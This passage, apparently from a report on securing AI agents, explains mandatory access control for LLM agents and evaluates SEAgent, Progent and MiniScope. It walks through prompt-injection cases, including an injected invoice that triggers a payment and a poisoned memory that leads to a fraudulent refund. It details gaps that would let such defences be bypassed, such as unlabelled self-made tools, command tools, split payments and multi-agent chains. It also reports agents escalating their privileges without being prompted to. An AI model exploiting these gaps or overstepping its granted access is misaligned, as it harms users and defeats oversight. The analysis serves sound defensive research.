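A reviewer who registers the report tool can inspect its code but can't foresee every call Ruth's agent will make with it. Mandatory access control checks each call as it happens, against rules the agent can't change. The more familiar discretionary access control lets the owner of a file decide who else may use it, whereas under mandatory access control an administrator sets rules for the whole system that neither users nor their programs can override. SELinux, a set of security extensions for Linux, works this way.

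### Rules in a prompt and rules outside the model

A developer can also write permission rules into an agent's prompt. *OverAct* (2026) includes several examples, such as a list of permitted tools with an instruction not to call any others, and an instruction to "Follow the principle of least privilege." These rules work only if the model follows them, and a hidden instruction may cause it not to.

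A rule enforced outside the model still works when the model does not follow it. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested five models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, with hidden instructions to call tools outside their tasks. The models selected some of these calls, but no harmful call ran under any of the three setups that enforced the task's scope. The two more elaborate setups did no better than a fixed scope.

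Developers may have to add this protection themselves. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they let developers choose an agent's tools but didn't, by default, check whether each call was authorised.

### Escalation as an unnecessary action

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu et al., 2026) proposes SEAgent, a mandatory access control system for agents. It defines escalation as taking an action τ outside T_q, the smallest set of actions that would fulfil the user's request q (τ ∉ T_q). Actions include details such as who receives a payment, and messages to other agents count as actions.

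Suppose Ruth asks her agent to summarise a supplier's invoice, and a hidden instruction in the invoice makes the agent pay it. T_q contains only the call that fetches the invoice, so the payment counts as escalation, even though Ruth's agent has permission to approve payments. Under the first section's definition, the agent would be only a confused deputy. That definition also counts an unapproved path to more permissions as escalation even if the agent never uses it, whereas the definition here requires the agent to act.

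The researchers assume an all-knowing oracle could supply T_q for every request, but they acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. SEAgent therefore looks for patterns that suggest an attack instead of comparing calls with T_q.

The researchers identify five routes to escalation, one for each way that text or commands can move through the system.

| Route | SEAgent's defence |
|---|---|
| A malicious user makes a harmful request | Separate context and memory for each user |
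| A tool returns text with a hidden instruction | Rules about what may follow the use of certain tools |
| A database that the agent searches contains a hidden instruction | A rule about unverified databases |
| One agent persuades another to act for it | A rule about unverified agents |
| An unverified agent calls a sensitive tool itself | The same rule about unverified agents |

### How SEAgent decides on a call

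Every tool has five labels. They record what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive the operation is (low, moderate or high), whether its output is trusted or unfiltered, and whether that output is general or personal. Databases have only the last two labels, and agents have only the label for trust.

SEAgent also draws a graph of where information has travelled. With Ruth's invoice, it would work as follows.

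1. Ruth makes her request. SEAgent starts a graph with an arrow from Ruth to her agent.
2. The agent fetches the invoice from the supplier's website. SEAgent adds the fetching tool to the graph and, when the text comes back, draws an arrow from the tool to the agent. The tool's labels include "external" and "unfiltered".
3. The agent tries to call the payment tool, which has the labels "execute" and "high". SEAgent adds this tool to the graph before the call runs.
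4. The graph now has a path from the fetching tool through the agent to the payment tool. One rule denies any write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity that follows unfiltered external information, so SEAgent blocks the payment.

SEAgent doesn't have to recognise the hidden instruction. But it would draw the same graph if Ruth had asked her agent to fetch the invoice and pay it, so the rule would still block the payment even though it would then belong to T_q.

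Each rule consists of a path, a condition on the labels along it, and a response: allow the call, deny it or ask the user. The four rules the researchers wrote for their tests all deny calls. One is the rule in the example. Another stops an agent from sending email after it has used a highly sensitive tool that returns personal data. The other two stop unverified databases and unverified agents from triggering any tool above low sensitivity.

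SEAgent applies the most specific matching rule, and allows the call if no rule matches. If that rule's action is "ask", the user can refuse, allow the call once, or always allow that pattern. Choosing "always allow" creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the general rules, so a tired user can weaken the policy with one click, even though the agent can't change the rules itself. A company can avoid this by using "deny" for anything important.

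After each request, SEAgent clears the graph and the agent's context. It keeps past requests and tool results in a store that records where each came from, and a separate model selects the ones relevant to the next request. When SEAgent returns an item to the agent's context, it also restores the item's source to the graph. If Ruth asks about the invoice again tomorrow, the graph will again link it to the supplier's website.

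### Test results

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, an earlier defence in which a central model plans the work and separate models run the tools. The InjecAgent and AgentDojo benchmarks test whether hidden instructions succeed. API-Bank measures how many tool calls and arguments are correct in tasks without an attacker.

| Test | Undefended agent | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
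|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, instructions in tool results: attacks that succeeded | 7.2% to 46.1% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, instructions in a database: attacks that succeeded | 49.7% to 80.0% | 43.0% to 54.6% when they reached the planner | 0% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 39.1% | 0.8% | 0% |
| API-Bank, one tool: correct calls | 70.3% | 54.0% | 74.7% |
| API-Bank, two tools: correct calls | 79.3% | 37.3% | 71.3% |
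| API-Bank, three or more tools: correct calls | 63.4% | 37.3% | 67.9% |

SEAgent's zero scores don't cover every escalation route. For the two routes that involve other agents, the researchers ran only a case study, in which a third-party search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door. They didn't test malicious users, arguing instead that keeping users' data separate solves the problem.

The results also depend on correct labels, which OpenAI's o1 model proposed and people corrected. On InjecAgent's 80 tools, the model and people agreed closely overall (0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less closely on sensitivity (0.77). For example, the model rated a web-navigation tool as low sensitivity, while people rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site. SEAgent's rule about external information does not apply to low-sensitivity tools, so a mistake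 like this can let an attack through.

The larger gap is that Ji and colleagues measured task completion on API-Bank and a benchmark from AWS, but not on AgentDojo, so their results don't show how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the rules would have blocked. A system that blocked every payment after reading any outside text would also have a 0% attack success rate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that researchers should judge such systems by false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop.

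On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two tasks, both involving three or more tools. In each, the agent looked something up on Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers might then be able to use it to manipulate the agent.

The researchers ran those API-Bank tests with SEAgent's memory system off. When they turned it on and used the benchmark's original conversations, average correctness was 68.3%, compared with 73.0% for the undefended agent. On two-tool tasks, it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. SEAgent also used about a third more tokens, the units of text that models process, and one-tool tasks took 5.8 seconds instead of 1.8.

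SEAgent did better in the longer AWS conversations. With it, agents met 74.2% of their goals in travel planning, compared with 72.0% without it, and 63.1% in mortgage applications, compared with 52.5%. They used 32% to 39% fewer tokens. However, the researchers had turned off the labels and rules because the benchmark's tools were only descriptions. These figures measure the benefit of the memory system and don't show how much the security rules would hinder agents. The rule checker ran in less than a hundredth of a second.

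### Trusted tools and obedient agents

Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted developer kit. This excludes the report tool, which Tom's agent wrote itself, and any other tool an agent makes while it works. SEAgent's labels are fixed before the agent starts, so a new tool would have none. Going by its wording, the rule about external information wouldn't cover a tool without a sensitivity label, and SEAgent allows calls that match no rule.

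If the agent instead runs its script through a general command tool, SEAgent detects only one call to that tool, whatever the script does. Labelling the command tool "high" would stop the agent from running any script after reading an outside document, while labelling it "low" would let a script approve a payment without triggering the rule. A company could have the reviewer who registers a tool also assign its labels, and could treat all unlabelled tools as highly sensitive.

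Even tools from other developers may not deserve this trust. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 published skills and found 6,590, almost one in ten, that could take actions beyond the user's task.

The researchers also assume that agents escalate only in response to hostile input. The security company Irregular's *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026) reports that agents doing routine tasks in a simulated corporate network escalated their privileges without adversarial prompting. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios that found a milder form of the problem. Six of the 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

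SEAgent's rules wouldn't catch most such behaviour. Three of the four rules apply only when something unverified or unfiltered has entered the graph. When Vuppala's assistant called the permission endpoint, the path would have run from the tester to the assistant to the endpoint, with nothing suspicious on it. This was still escalation by the researchers' definition, because the task required only filing a request. An administrator could add a rule denying that assistant the endpoint, but only after recognising the danger.

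### Authorised calls that add up

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026), which covers 116 papers, objects to judging an agent one call at a time. It argues that agents can cause harm through "the composition of authorized actions" even when no single action is harmful. *CreepScope* (2026) similarly distinguishes between authorising each call and keeping an agent's access to a minimum throughout its lifetime.

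SEAgent's graph addresses part of this objection by connecting an agent's reading of a salary record with a later email, so a rule can deny the email. SEAgent also does much of what Chu recommends, because its labels mark how far to trust each tool result. Chu traces attacks through tools to a single cause, the lack of any such mark on the tool results that agents take in.

It is less certain that the rules cover chains of several agents. The researchers say that a wildcard in the middle of a rule's path covers indirect routes, but their published algorithm compares a rule only with paths of the same length, so a wildcard would stand for exactly one agent or tool. If the algorithm works as published, the email rule would catch an agent that reads salaries and emails them itself, but not one that passes them to a second agent to email. A company should test longer chains before relying on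 these rules.

Delayed effects are even harder to handle. Chu describes a customer-support agent that reads a receipt containing a hidden instruction and saves the instruction to memory as a rule about refunds. Six weeks later, the agent recalls the rule and approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. The logs of both sessions look routine. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another.

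SEAgent could stop this attack if it had stored the receipt in its own memory, because recalling the receipt would also retrieve the record of its untrusted source. But if the agent had copied the instruction into an ordinary file, it would later read the instruction through a local file tool. SEAgent labels tools, not individual pieces of text, so it would no longer connect the instruction to the receipt.

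SEAgent would also miss the report tool's leak of salary details. It keeps a separate graph for each user, which protects users from each other but also means that neither graph would show both Ruth's agent writing to the shared folder and Tom's agent reading from it.

Some totals can't be expressed as a path. Suppose Ruth's agent may approve payments of up to £1,000 and makes ten payments of £900 to the same supplier. Each payment is within the limit, but they total £9,000. SEAgent's rules can check labels and search a call's details for a text pattern, but they can't add up amounts or count calls. The payment system would need its own limit on the total.

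A company can check for some dangerous combinations of permissions before it deploys its agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analyzing how permissions held by different agents might combine, to identify combinations that need an approval step or a redesign. The company would still need to track calls at run time, because permissions alone don't show what information an agent will pass on.

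### Who writes the policy and who can change it

SEAgent relies on people to write general rules in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead has a language model write a policy for each task. The policy lists the permitted tools and the details each call may contain, and ordinary software checks every call against it. For Ruth's summary, the policy might allow the agent to fetch that invoice and nothing else.

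The model can propose changes to the policy as the agent learns more. Progent accepts a change automatically only if the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked. It checks this with a solver, a program that decides questions of logic. Somebody has to approve any other change. A hidden instruction might therefore persuade the model to propose allowing a payment, but the proposal has no effect unless the approver accepts it. OpenClaw's repaired approval function compares scopes in the same way.

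*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent because hostile tool results might lead it to loosen its own policy. The solver's check addresses this criticism if the approver is careful. However, a company can configure Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which in effect lets the model widen its own policy.

Shi and colleagues used that permissive setting for their main tests, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. The success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. When the first policy was left unchanged, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, none did. 6% of the changes needed approval, so reviewers would see far fewer requests than if they had to approve every call.

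The system guarantees that permissions won't expand beyond the first policy without approval, but nobody reviews that first policy unless the company chooses manual approval. If Ruth's request is vague, the first policy may already be too broad. Companies can add fixed rules that take priority over the model's policy, such as a ban on payments to new suppliers.

| | SEAgent | Progent |
|---|---|---|
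| Who writes the policy? | People write the rules. A model proposes the labels and people check them | A model writes a policy for each task. People can add fixed rules |
| Can the model change it? | No, but users can add permanent exceptions when a rule asks them | It can narrow the policy. Wider access needs approval, which a company can automate |
| What if no rule covers a call? | SEAgent allows it | Progent blocks it |
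| How do earlier calls matter? | Rules can refer to where information came from | The model can revise the policy after each call |

Progent's default is safer for tools that agents write themselves, because it blocks a new tool until an approved policy includes it. But if the policy allows the agent to run any script, the agent can run the new tool that way. Progent also doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the access a task needs, so Ruth's ten payments could pass if her task required her agent to pay that supplier.

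MiniScope, another system for limiting agents' permissions, relies less on a model's judgement. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), it uses the hierarchy of scopes that online services already define, in which a broad scope includes narrower ones. When the hierarchy leaves more than one option, MiniScope assigns each a penalty and calculates which has the lowest.

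There may not be a single smallest set of permissions, though. Suppose the chart agent could do its job with access either to every file in one folder or to spreadsheets in all folders. Neither option includes the other, so the hierarchy can't be used to tell which is narrower. The choice then depends on the costs assigned to each option, so whoever sets those costs determines part of the policy.
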